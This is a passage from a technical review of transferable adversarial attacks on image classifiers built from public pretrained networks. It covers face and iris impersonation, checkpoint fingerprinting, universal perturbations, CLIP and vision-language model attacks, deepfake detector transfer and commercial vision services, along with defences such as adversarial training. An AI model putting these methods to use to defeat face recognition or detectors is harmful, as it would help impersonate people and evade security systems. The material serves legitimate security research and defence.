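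| Task | Public network | Frozen layers | Reference image's label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | VGG-16, ImageNet | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | VGG-16, ImageNet | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 1.1% | 37.25% |

In a later experiment in the same paper, the targeted success rate for irises is 100%. The untargeted rate is not very informative, because the iris classifier was so sensitive to noise that almost any perturbation caused an error.

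The success rates fall as developers freeze fewer layers, but the four classifiers also differ in task, perturbation limit and, for flowers, architecture. Comparing attacks on different layers of the same classifier avoids these differences. For faces, matching any layer from the 13th to the 15th succeeded more than 88% of the time, while matching the 10th or any earlier layer succeeded at most about 1% of the time. For traffic signs, success peaked at the 10th layer, the last frozen one. Earlier layers were harder to imitate, and fine-tuning had changed the later ones.

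Fine-tuning every layer did not always help. Wang and colleagues followed a public tutorial for the programming library PyTorch to build a classifier for ants and bees. The targeted attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with a frozen backbone and 87.4% after full fine-tuning. They suggest that 25 passes through the data at a low learning rate hardly changed the weights. The attack was also easier here than on the flowers, because with only two classes every error produces the label the attacker wants.

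Developers with little data may have no good alternative to freezing layers. When Wang and colleagues had only 50 photographs per person, their face classifier was 97.69% accurate with 15 layers frozen, but 19.1% accurate with only 13 frozen.

An attack on the public network's own classes works much less well. The researchers used the Carlini and Wagner attack to make images that the public networks misclassified, but fewer than 0.3% of these images fooled the new classifiers. An image that just crosses the boundary between two ImageNet classes may not cross any boundary in an iris classifier. *Smart App Attack* (2022), a study of networks in Android apps, found a similar difference with three flower classifiers built on frozen public backbones. Its own method had a success rate at least 133% higher than that of an attack based on the pretrained network's classes.

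### Finding out which checkpoint the target uses

The attacker also has to know which public network the developer started from. Wang and colleagues showed that a frozen backbone can give this away. A linear final layer computes

W · T(x) + b,

where W holds its weights and b holds one constant per class. For each candidate network, the researchers computed images that make all the features close to zero. If the target uses that candidate, only b remains. The constants in b were almost equal in the classifiers they examined, so the target gave every class nearly the same score. With any other backbone, the features did not cancel and the scores stayed very unequal.

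They measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure how unevenly wealth is distributed. It is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a single value dominates. Across seven classifiers and seven candidate networks, the correct candidate always gave a coefficient of 0.058 or less, and the wrong candidates gave at least 0.443. The method even distinguished two releases of Inception v3, a CNN from Google.

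This method of identifying the target's pretrained network works only when the developer has frozen every layer before the final one, and the attacker must see the target's scores or probabilities as well as its label. A failed identification is still useful to the attacker, because it suggests that the target uses an unknown network or has retrained layers and would be harder to fool.

### A defence that moves the features

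The attack relies on the target's features matching the public ones, so Wang and colleagues tried to make them differ. They unfroze every layer and continued training on the same task data, while requiring the features at layer K to differ from the public network's by a set amount. Features with large weights in the next layer counted more toward this difference. The table shows the effect.

| | Faces, before | Faces, after | Irises, before | Irises, after |
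|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 98.55% | 95.69% | 88.27% | 91.0% |
| Targeted attack succeeds | 92.6% | 30.87% | 100% | 12.6% |
| Untargeted attack succeeds | 100% | 91.45% | 100% | 94.83% |

The defence greatly reduced impersonation. It made the face classifier slightly less accurate and the iris classifier more accurate. The defence also hid which public network the classifier came from. But it did little against an attacker who only wants to avoid recognition, since more than nine in ten untargeted attacks still worked. For faces, the training took two hours instead of several minutes.

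Wang and colleagues see no clear way around the defence, because an attacker without the task data can't reproduce the retrained network. But they did not test the defence against attacks adapted to it, and adapted attacks broke most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined.

A defence that needed less computation was to delete random pixels before classification and take a majority vote over three attempts. For faces, this lowered the success rate of targeted attacks to 30.3%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 91.4%. It was unusable on the noise-sensitive iris classifier, where deleting just 2% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 51.93%. Attackers can also counter this defence by including random deletions when they compute the perturbation.

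### Attacks without any task data

The attacker in these experiments needs a suitable reference image, such as a photograph of the person to impersonate. *Headless Horseman* (2020) removes this requirement for untargeted attacks. Its attacker knows the frozen backbone but has no task data and doesn't know the classes or how many there are.

The paper first tests whether an attack needs a final layer. The test attack averages the surrogate's features for each class, then pushes an image's features away from the average for its own class and towards the averages for the others. On separately trained ResNet-18s, this worked about as well as ordinary PGD. At a budget of 8/255, it reduced the targets' accuracy to 10.57%, compared with 11.01% for PGD.

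The main experiment uses a CIFAR-10 classifier built on a frozen ImageNet ResNet. The attacker gives the image to the original ImageNet network, picks an ImageNet class to which it assigns a high probability, and uses PGD to push the image towards that class. The class doesn't have to be in CIFAR-10, because the aim is only to change the features. With 80 steps and a perturbation size of 8/255, the classifier's error rate rose from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the ResNet.

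This success seems to conflict with the result of less than 0.3% that Wang and colleagues got when they attacked the public networks' own classes. The results probably differ because the Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary, while 80 steps of PGD can use the whole perturbation budget and move the features much further. The CIFAR-10 classifier was also unusually sensitive to noise.

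Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, looked for images that a face-recognition system would confidently accept as one of its registered people, assuming the attacker has no photographs of those people. Using the public VGG-Face network, whose last frozen layer outputs 4,096 features, they computed an image that makes one feature extremely large and keeps the rest near zero.

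This attack exploits the softmax function at the end of the classifier. When a feature's value is large enough, softmax turns a small difference in weights into near certainty. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.03 for one person and 0.02 for another. If its value is 50, the scores are 1.5 and 1.0, and softmax gives the first person a probability of 62%. If its value is 1,000, the scores are 30 and 20, and the probability is 99.995%.

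Rezaei and Liu trained new final layers to recognize between 5 and 20 people. With five people, 87.82% of the computed images were assigned to one of them with over 99% confidence, compared with 12.60% of photographs of strangers. With 20 people, the rate for computed images was 79.16%. An attacker can't choose the person in advance but can try more images. On average, it took about 48 attempts to trigger all five people and 413 to trigger all 20. Retraining more layers made the attack less effective, but it still worked.

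The attacker can start from a blank picture and doesn't have to keep the result close to a photograph, so the computed images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The attack is easy to detect. The largest feature value for any normal face was about 47, far below the attack's 1,000. When the researchers limited the attack to a value of 200, its success rate fell below 0.3%. A developer could therefore block this version by rejecting images with abnormally large feature values, but might also reject some real faces.

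### One perturbation for many fine-tuned networks

An attacker can also prepare a single universal perturbation on the public network and add it to images submitted to any classifier built from that network. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, designed such a pattern to survive full fine-tuning. They compared networks before and after fine-tuning and found that the early layers changed least. They therefore looked for the perturbation δ that makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible, by maximising the average over many images of

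‖f₁(x + δ)‖²,

where f₁ is the output of the first layer. The strong responses mask the useful features. To keep the pattern from depending too much on ImageNet, they also computed it on random noise with varying brightness and contrast.

The budget was 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, and the attacker knew nothing about the ten new tasks. The table gives the average error rate after fine-tuning, including the errors the networks already made on clean images.

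| Pretrained network | Best earlier attack | Ban and Dong's attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.28% | 77.80% |
| ResNet-101 | 59.34% | 72.20% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.69% | 95.30% |

These are averages, and the error rate varied widely between tasks. For ResNet-101, it ranged from 11.40% to 94.99%, so the same pattern made some classifiers fail on almost every image and hardly affected others. The vision transformer did worst of the three models, which shows that this vulnerability doesn't depend on convolution. But its pretraining method was also different, so the result is only weak evidence about whether transformers are more vulnerable in general.

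The attack that works best on a public network may not work best on networks fine-tuned from it. One ordinary universal perturbation made ResNet-101 misclassify 88.14% of ImageNet images, but only 43.86% of images on average after fine-tuning. The basic version of Ban and Dong's attack caused errors on only 37.44% of ImageNet images, but 66.95% after fine-tuning. Ban and Dong attribute this to their method's update steps, which point in similar directions across different images. The average cosine between steps is 0.61, compared with close to zero for the ordinary attack. A pattern that depends less on individual images should carry over better to a new dataset.

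Ban and Dong's attack worked best on the early layers, while Wang and colleagues had most success with the last frozen layer. The two attacks have different aims. Wang and colleagues imitate a particular face, which means matching the features that distinguish people, and these appear late in the network. Ban and Dong try to cause any error, so they only need to disrupt the signal, and an early disruption passes through all the later layers.

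Longer fine-tuning did not remove the weakness. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, one network had 55.02% accuracy under attack after five passes through the data. By the 19th pass, its accuracy on clean images had risen by 1.63 points, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 28.96%. Li and colleagues observed a similar decline in robustness during fine-tuning.

### Public image-text encoders

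Many developers now start from networks trained on images with captions instead of ImageNet labels. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption close together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

CLIP can classify images without further training. The developer writes a short text for each class, and the classifier picks the text whose embedding is most similar to the image's. These texts replace the final layer, so an attacker who guesses them has the whole classifier. Developers also connect CLIP encoders to language models to build vision-language models, which describe images and answer questions about them.

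In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the feature-matching argument to such encoders. They trained a second network to perturb each image so that its features come close to those of one reference image, with a penalty for visible changes. With a CLIP vision transformer, the new classifier gave altered images the reference image's label at least 97% of the time in eight of nine combinations of datasets, and 67.67% in the ninth. Lei and colleagues give no value for their perturbation budget, so these rates can't be compared directly with those of other attacks.

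Most of Lei and colleagues' experiments used small ResNet-18 encoders pretrained without labels on CIFAR-10. After developers fine-tuned all the layers on STL-10, the targeted attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time on average for five of six encoders, and 84.26% for the other, far above the 1.1% that Wang and colleagues found for flowers. Lei and colleagues attribute their success to how little the encoders changed during fine-tuning. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 also show mostly the same kinds of animals and vehicles, so the new task required little change to the features. Guessing the right class is also easier with ten classes than with 102.

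Attackers may not need the exact checkpoint their target uses. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used up to 64 public CLIP encoders to make one universal perturbation, then tested it on nine others. The perturbation pushes an altered image's embedding away from the original's. To save computation, each optimization step uses only a few of the encoders, mainly those that the current perturbation fools least.

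They measured success as the share of its original score that a target loses, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. With a budget of 12/255, the average loss over eight classification datasets was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with a choice of 16 and 75.6% with a choice of 64. The same perturbation also lowered the captioning scores of four vision-language models by 28.6% to 64.1% on one standard set of photographs. The effect was sometimes much smaller, with MiniGPT-4 losing only 4.0% on one question-answering dataset.

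None of the surrogates was a target or the encoder inside one of the vision-language models, so these figures measure transfer between related public networks, not the effect of shared weights. An attacker who knows the exact encoder should have an easier task, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. Attacks made on convolutional surrogates transferred poorly to transformers, while attacks made on transformers did transfer to CNNs, as in the earlier comparisons of ImageNet networks.

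*LAMP* (2026) trains a universal perturbation on Mantis-CLIP, a public model that answers questions about several images at once, and tests it on models with different image encoders. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) designs a defence against an attacker who has the public encoder and whose attack must still work after the encoder is fine-tuned.

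### Attacks outside research

In the experiments described here, researchers attacked networks they had built or downloaded. Wang and colleagues followed public tutorials from Google, Microsoft and PyTorch, and their attacks on the resulting frozen-backbone classifiers succeeded 96.5% and 99.4% of the time. For ethical reasons, they did not attack customers' systems, and they shared their findings with Google, Microsoft and Facebook before publication. Their results show that the standard instructions of 2018 could produce vulnerable classifiers, but not whether anyone has used the method to cause harm.

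A deployed system may also be harder to attack than a laboratory copy. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) lists three obstacles: JPEG compression can erase a faint perturbation, a detector may reject the image before it reaches the classifier, and visible noise may attract attention. The paper studies attackers who know nothing about the system and send it many queries, which can alert the operator. An attacker with the public checkpoint can do nearly all the work offline and submit one finished image, so query limits offer little protection. Compression and visible noise remain problems, because the features have to match after the system processes the image.

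## How much do shared pretraining, architecture and data each contribute?

Networks that start from the same public checkpoint also share an architecture and pretraining data. To measure what each contributes, researchers have to change one while keeping the others fixed. Two studies come closest to doing this, one on medical images and one on deepfake detectors.

### Medical images, with and without ImageNet

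Bortsova and colleagues trained networks to find serious diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and breast cancer that had spread to lymph node tissue. For each task, they trained four copies each of two CNN designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on the same images. Two copies of each design started from ImageNet weights and two from random weights. They attacked one network and showed the altered images to another. The attacks used FGSM and 20-step PGD, and changed each pixel value by at most about 2.5 brightness steps. Randomly shuffling the perturbations made them almost harmless, so the damage did not come from noise alone.

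The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The diseased image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0 means the attack has reversed the ranking, so every diseased image scores lower than every healthy one.

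The table gives the average AUC over both attacks and both designs.

| Target's starting weights | Surrogate | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | Random, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | Random, different architecture | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
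| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random | Random, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | Random, different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | ImageNet, same architecture | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random | ImageNet, different architecture | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On eye images, the success of an attack depended most on whether the surrogate and the target had the same pretraining. A pretrained surrogate with the target's architecture reduced a pretrained target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, and a pretrained surrogate with a different architecture reduced it to 0.24. A randomly initialised surrogate with the target's architecture reduced it only to 0.80, so pretraining had not made the target fragile to every attack. When the target was randomly initialised, pretrained surrogates did less damage than randomly initialised ones.

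The effect was smaller on chest X-rays, and part of it came from the pretrained target itself being more vulnerable. Attacks made with a randomly initialised surrogate of a different architecture lowered the pretrained target's AUC by 0.19 and the randomly initialised target's by 0.11.

On tissue images the comparison reversed, because attacks transferred unusually well between randomly initialised networks. Attacks between two pretrained networks of the same design reduced the AUC to 0.61, while attacks between two randomly initialised ones reduced it to 0.41. An attacker facing a pretrained tissue classifier would still have done best with a pretrained surrogate of the same design, because a randomly initialised one reduced the AUC to 0.71.

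Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pretraining increased transfer most where it most improved accuracy. It raised the AUC on clean images by 0.08 for eyes and 0.03 for chests, but did not raise it for tissue. They suggest that a network keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet when it is useful for the new task. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three datasets.

### Training on different images

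To test the effect of task data, Bortsova and colleagues split each training set into two halves with no patients in common. They trained a randomly initialised target on one half, and trained surrogates on the same half, the other half, or 50% of the other half. The table gives the target's AUC.

| Surrogate | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
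| Same architecture, other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, 50% of other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, 50% of other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Changing the images protected the eye classifier about as much as changing the architecture did (0.56 and 0.55). On the other two tasks, the architecture mattered more. The two halves came from the same collection, so a hospital's private images would probably differ more from an attacker's than these did. On eye images, the surrogate also became much weaker with fewer training images, but in the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, a fifth of the data was almost enough.

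Private task data gave much less protection when the pretraining was public. In a further experiment, the targets trained on only a tenth of one half of the data (about 3,900 photographs for eyes), and the surrogates trained on the other half.

| Target and surrogate | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ImageNet: no attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Both ImageNet: same architecture | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
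| Both ImageNet: different architecture | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Both random: no attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Both random: same architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Both random: different architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The pretrained eye classifier lost nearly all its ability to rank patients, even though the attacker had none of its training images. The randomly initialised one hardly changed, but it had performed poorly even before the attack. On tissue images, pretraining now made attacks slightly more effective, so the earlier reversal did not hold for small training sets.

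### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, studied networks that judge whether a picture of a face is authentic or made or altered by AI. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of the following:

- six backbone designs: the CNNs ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4, and the transformers DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T;
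- two kinds of pretraining: ImageNet, or recognising people's faces;
- five training sets: swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, wholly generated faces, edited faces, or all four together.

Each of the 60 detectors was used to alter 2,000 fake images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the altered images were tested on the other 59. An attack counted as successful if the target detector classified the original image as fake and the altered one as authentic.

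One attack was AutoAttack, without the part whose loss requires at least three classes. The other, CW-EOT, is a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that is designed to make the surrogate detector wrong by a fixed margin. At each of its 100 steps, it averages over ten slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image. Both attacks fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.52%.

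Simple averages could mislead, because two detectors with the same backbone may or may not also share pretraining and training data. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs that were alike in everything else. For example, in 36 pairs, one for each combination of backbones, the surrogate has ImageNet pretraining and learned from swapped faces, while the target has face-recognition pretraining and learned from edited faces. The two backbones match in six of these pairs. The researchers subtracted the average success rate of the other 30 pairs from that of these six. They repeated this for every combination of pretraining and training data that allowed a comparison, then averaged the differences. They treated the other factors in the same way.

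The table gives the increase in attack success in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone design | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Family only (both CNNs or both transformers) | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

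All four factors helped both attacks, but their order of importance depended on the attack. Backbone design mattered most for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered most for CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same design respond similarly to small changes to an image, that networks trained on the same data rely on some of the same patterns, and that each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other. They did not measure gradients or features, so this explanation is untested.

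The measured effect of training data is probably too low, because all 60 detectors learned from the same authentic photographs and only the fakes differed. Each kind of pretraining, however, had its own task as well as its own data, and most detectors with ImageNet pretraining also rescaled pixel values differently from those with face-recognition pretraining.

Each of the 60 detectors comes from a single training run with the same random seed. The confidence intervals reflect how much the results depend on individual detectors, but not how much retraining every detector would change the results. The main pattern held when any one backbone or training set was removed from the analysis.

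These detectors did not show the asymmetry between CNNs and transformers that Mahmood et al. and Benz et al. found. Attacks from transformers to CNNs succeeded 2.3 points less often than attacks in the other direction under AutoAttack, and 0.9 points more often under CW-EOT. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Many weak surrogates together

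A target can be vulnerable to an attacker with many surrogates even if the average success rate is low. Mamede and colleagues excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone design or had been trained on all of the target's fake images. This left 30 or 40 surrogates per target and, with two attacks each, 60 or 80 altered versions of every image. In 64.48% of cases, at least one version fooled the target.

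Small chances add up over many attempts. If each of 60 versions had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 70% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some images are easier to attack than others.

The 64.48% is an upper bound for these surrogates and attacks, since it assumes that the attacker always picks the right version. An attacker who could submit every version and see the answers would reach it, but one with a single attempt would have to guess and would do much worse. A perturbation optimised against several surrogates at once might do better, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

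The exclusions also left in surrogates with the same kind of pretraining as the target. Their backbones differed from the target's, so none shared its starting weights, but shared pretraining data may still account for much of the remaining success.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) argues that nobody can test a network against every possible surrogate. It proposes choosing some surrogates with internal features similar to the target's and some with dissimilar ones.

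### Shared weights or shared pretraining data?

Two networks with different architectures can't start from the same weights, because the weights of one don't fit the other. If shared pretraining still helps an attack between them, the cause must be something else they have in common, such as the pretraining images, the labels or the training task. On the eye images, with different architectures, the pretrained target's AUC under attack fell from 0.86 to 0.24 when the surrogate started from ImageNet weights instead of random ones. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that shared initial weights are unlikely to be the only cause.

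The deepfake results support the same conclusion for CW-EOT. Sharing pretraining raises the success rate by an estimated 21.25 points, averaged over 870 matched comparisons. In 750 of these, the surrogate and target have different backbone designs. Even if the increase were the full 100 points in each of the other 120, it would still have to average at least 8.6 points across the 750. For AutoAttack, the overall increase is too small for this argument, and the 120 comparisons with shared weights could account for much of it.

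Identical starting weights may contribute further, but this is harder to establish. The next table shows how much AUC the pretrained medical targets lost, depending on what the surrogate shared with them.

| Shared with the target | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Task images and architecture | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Task images and ImageNet pretraining | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
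| All of these, and so the starting weights | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

On chest X-rays, sharing the architecture added 0.04 to the loss and sharing ImageNet pretraining added 0.09. Sharing both produced a loss of 0.47, which is 0.15 more than the 0.32 expected if the two effects simply added up. The excess was 0.10 for tissue images and 0.18 for eye images. Starting from the same weights would explain this excess.

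The deepfake detectors show a similar excess under AutoAttack. When the surrogate and target had different pretraining, attacks succeeded 2% or 3% of the time on average. One in six of these pairs shared a backbone design, so even if those pairs produced all the successes, their average success rate was at most about 18%. But sharing a design raised the success rate by 22.34 points overall, so it must have raised it by about 28 points or more when the pretraining also matched. In those cases, both detectors started from the same checkpoint.

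Both results could also arise because two ResNets trained separately on ImageNet learn more similar features than a ResNet and a transformer do. A direct test would be to train one architecture twice on ImageNet from different random weights, then fine-tune the target from one checkpoint and the surrogate from the other. Neither study included such a pair. The evidence therefore shows that shared pretraining helps attacks even without shared weights, but only suggests that shared weights help further.

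In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 352 classifiers from 21 families of public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between them. Their simplest attack uses only the public backbone and changes an image to turn its feature vector as far as possible from the original's direction. This generally worked better than attacking a surrogate fine-tuned with limited knowledge of how the developer had trained the target. Knowing the backbone's weights was about as useful as knowing everything else about the target's training. The surrogates came from the same backbones as the targets, so these comparisons don't measure how much worse an attacker would do with a different backbone.

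In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) attacked public CLIP encoders and tested the altered images on more than 20 CLIP-based models that outlined or located objects, wrote captions or answered questions. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attacks also worked on models whose encoder had a different architecture from the attacked one. Attacks made on encoders that shared the attacked CLIP encoder's architecture but were trained for ordinary classification transferred much less. This agrees with the low transfer that Li, Wang and colleagues found between networks trained by different methods, and suggests that the pretraining task matters as well as the images.

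*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) compares pretraining datasets more directly, though only on defended networks. It used ten kinds of encoder pretrained without labels on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Its defended classifiers resisted attacks from an encoder pretrained on the other dataset better than attacks from a different encoder pretrained on the same dataset as their own encoder.

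### When the attacker doesn't know the data or the classes

Transfer experiments usually train the surrogate on exactly the target's classes, which a real attacker may not know. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) varied both the share of classes that two networks had in common and the share of training images they had in common within those classes. The researchers trained all the networks from scratch and gave the surrogate and target the same ResNet design and equally large training sets. They measured success by the drop in the target's accuracy.

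One would expect more overlap to help the attacker, but the correlations with success did not always have the expected sign.

| Dataset | Shared classes | Shared images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, sharing images clearly helped. On CIFAR-10 it appeared to hurt, and Richards and colleagues have no explanation. Results also varied more between repeated runs when the networks shared fewer classes, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict whether an attack will work.

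They found a more regular pattern after changing the attack. At every step of PGD, they hid random sets of the surrogate's classes and averaged the resulting perturbations, so that the attack could not depend on classes the target might lack. The number of shared classes then made little difference, and success rose steadily with the proportion of shared images. The perturbation budget was 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these results may not apply to subtle changes.

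Attacks can transfer even when the networks share no classes and no training images. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer …?*, divided 30 groups of ImageNet classes between surrogates and targets. To make a target output "snake", a class the surrogates weren't trained on, they perturbed the image towards the surrogates' "lizard" class. They chose such substitute classes by querying the target a few times with ordinary photographs, in this case of lizards, and recording its predictions.

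Success depended heavily on the method of attack. With a budget of 16/255, pushing the surrogates' output towards "lizard" produced the answer "snake" 12.3% of the time. Pushing their internal features towards those of lizards raised this to 56.5%. When the researchers put all the dogs on one side and all the cats on the other, so that the two sides had less in common, the best targeted success rate fell from 69.2% to 44.8%.

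They also attacked classifiers of places, such as bookshops and campsites, using ImageNet surrogates. The two label lists shared only about ten classes. For the 20 target classes they tried, the attack on features caused errors on 75% to 95% of images. Keeping the task data and labels private therefore doesn't prevent transfer at this budget if the attacker's data contain similar things.

### Commercial vision services

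Commercial services are a harder test, because the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the training data. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four of these services with 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method, using 200 photographs for each of two tasks. The services return several labels from their own vocabularies, so they matched these labels by hand to ten ImageNet classes. They counted an attack as successful if no label for the correct class appeared with enough confidence.

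The middle column gives the average success rate for ResNet surrogates. The last column is for random noise. To make the noise, the researchers moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1, and they drew new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000.

| Service | Average over attacks | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 36.7% |
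| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun (Alibaba Cloud) | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The noise used no gradients, yet it succeeded more often than many gradient-based attacks. Several of those attacks look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and such changes rarely transferred. Across attack methods, the ℓ2 size of the change correlated with success at more than 0.8. The size of the change, rather than a weakness the services shared with the surrogate, may therefore explain much of the attacks' success. Mao and colleagues also warn against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on the chosen classes and confidence thresholds.

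Several rules from laboratory studies held less well here:

- **Simple surrogates are best.** The depth of a ResNet made no difference for recognising objects. Among VGG networks, the 16-layer version did 7.8 points better than the 11-layer one, but the 13-layer and 19-layer versions did not.
- **VGG networks make the best surrogates.** No architecture was consistently better than the others.
- **Targeted attacks almost never transfer.** The services returned the surrogate's wrong label for between 2.9% and 10.0% of images, which is low but clearly above zero.

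One-step attacks did transfer better than their many-step versions, as earlier laboratory work had found.

ImageNet pretraining of the surrogate had only a small effect. In object recognition, it lowered the error rate by 1.8 points and raised the rate of matching wrong labels by 2.0 points. In telling men from women in photographs, it raised the error rates by 1.3 to 1.9 points. These differences are much smaller than those on eye images. That would make sense if the services did not start from the same public networks, since pretraining helps an attacker mainly when the target shares it. But the companies' training methods are private, so the experiment can't confirm this.

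Image-labelling services remained vulnerable in newer tests. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) attacked services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. On average, the services labelled 60.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 22.9% after an attack published in 2023, and fewer still after the paper's own attack. Targeted attacks, which try to produce a chosen label, remain harder. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports that Google Cloud Vision was much harder to attack in this way than the usual laboratory networks.

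Researchers have since tested attacks on commercial models that accept both images and text. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) uses public CLIP encoders as surrogates to make adversarial images, then tests them on GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1, among others. It doesn't query these models while making the images.

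## What reduces the exposure, and at what cost?

A developer can train a network to tolerate adversarial changes, or can make it harder for an attacker to find a surrogate with the same weaknesses. If the attacker obtains the target's weights, a network trained to tolerate the changes keeps much of its accuracy under attack, while one protected only by unusual starting weights or a secret design loses nearly all of it.

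### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training is the main way to make a network tolerate the changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and E for the average over the training examples. The inner maximisation is an attack, which training programs approximate with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

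For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The cat-or-dog classifier computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, so an attacker with budget ε can lower a cat's score by at most ε × (2 + 3 + 1) = 6ε. Adversarial training in effect subtracts this penalty from every cat's score, and the penalty grows with the absolute size of the weights. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, the weak features averaged 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, and the attacker's budget was 0.06. A weight of 1 on one of these features adds 0.03 to the correct class's average score but lets the attacker subtract 0.06, so training pushes the weight towards zero. Losing these features is one reason robustness can reduce accuracy.

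TRADES, a variant that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates the two aims. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives its loss as

CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)),

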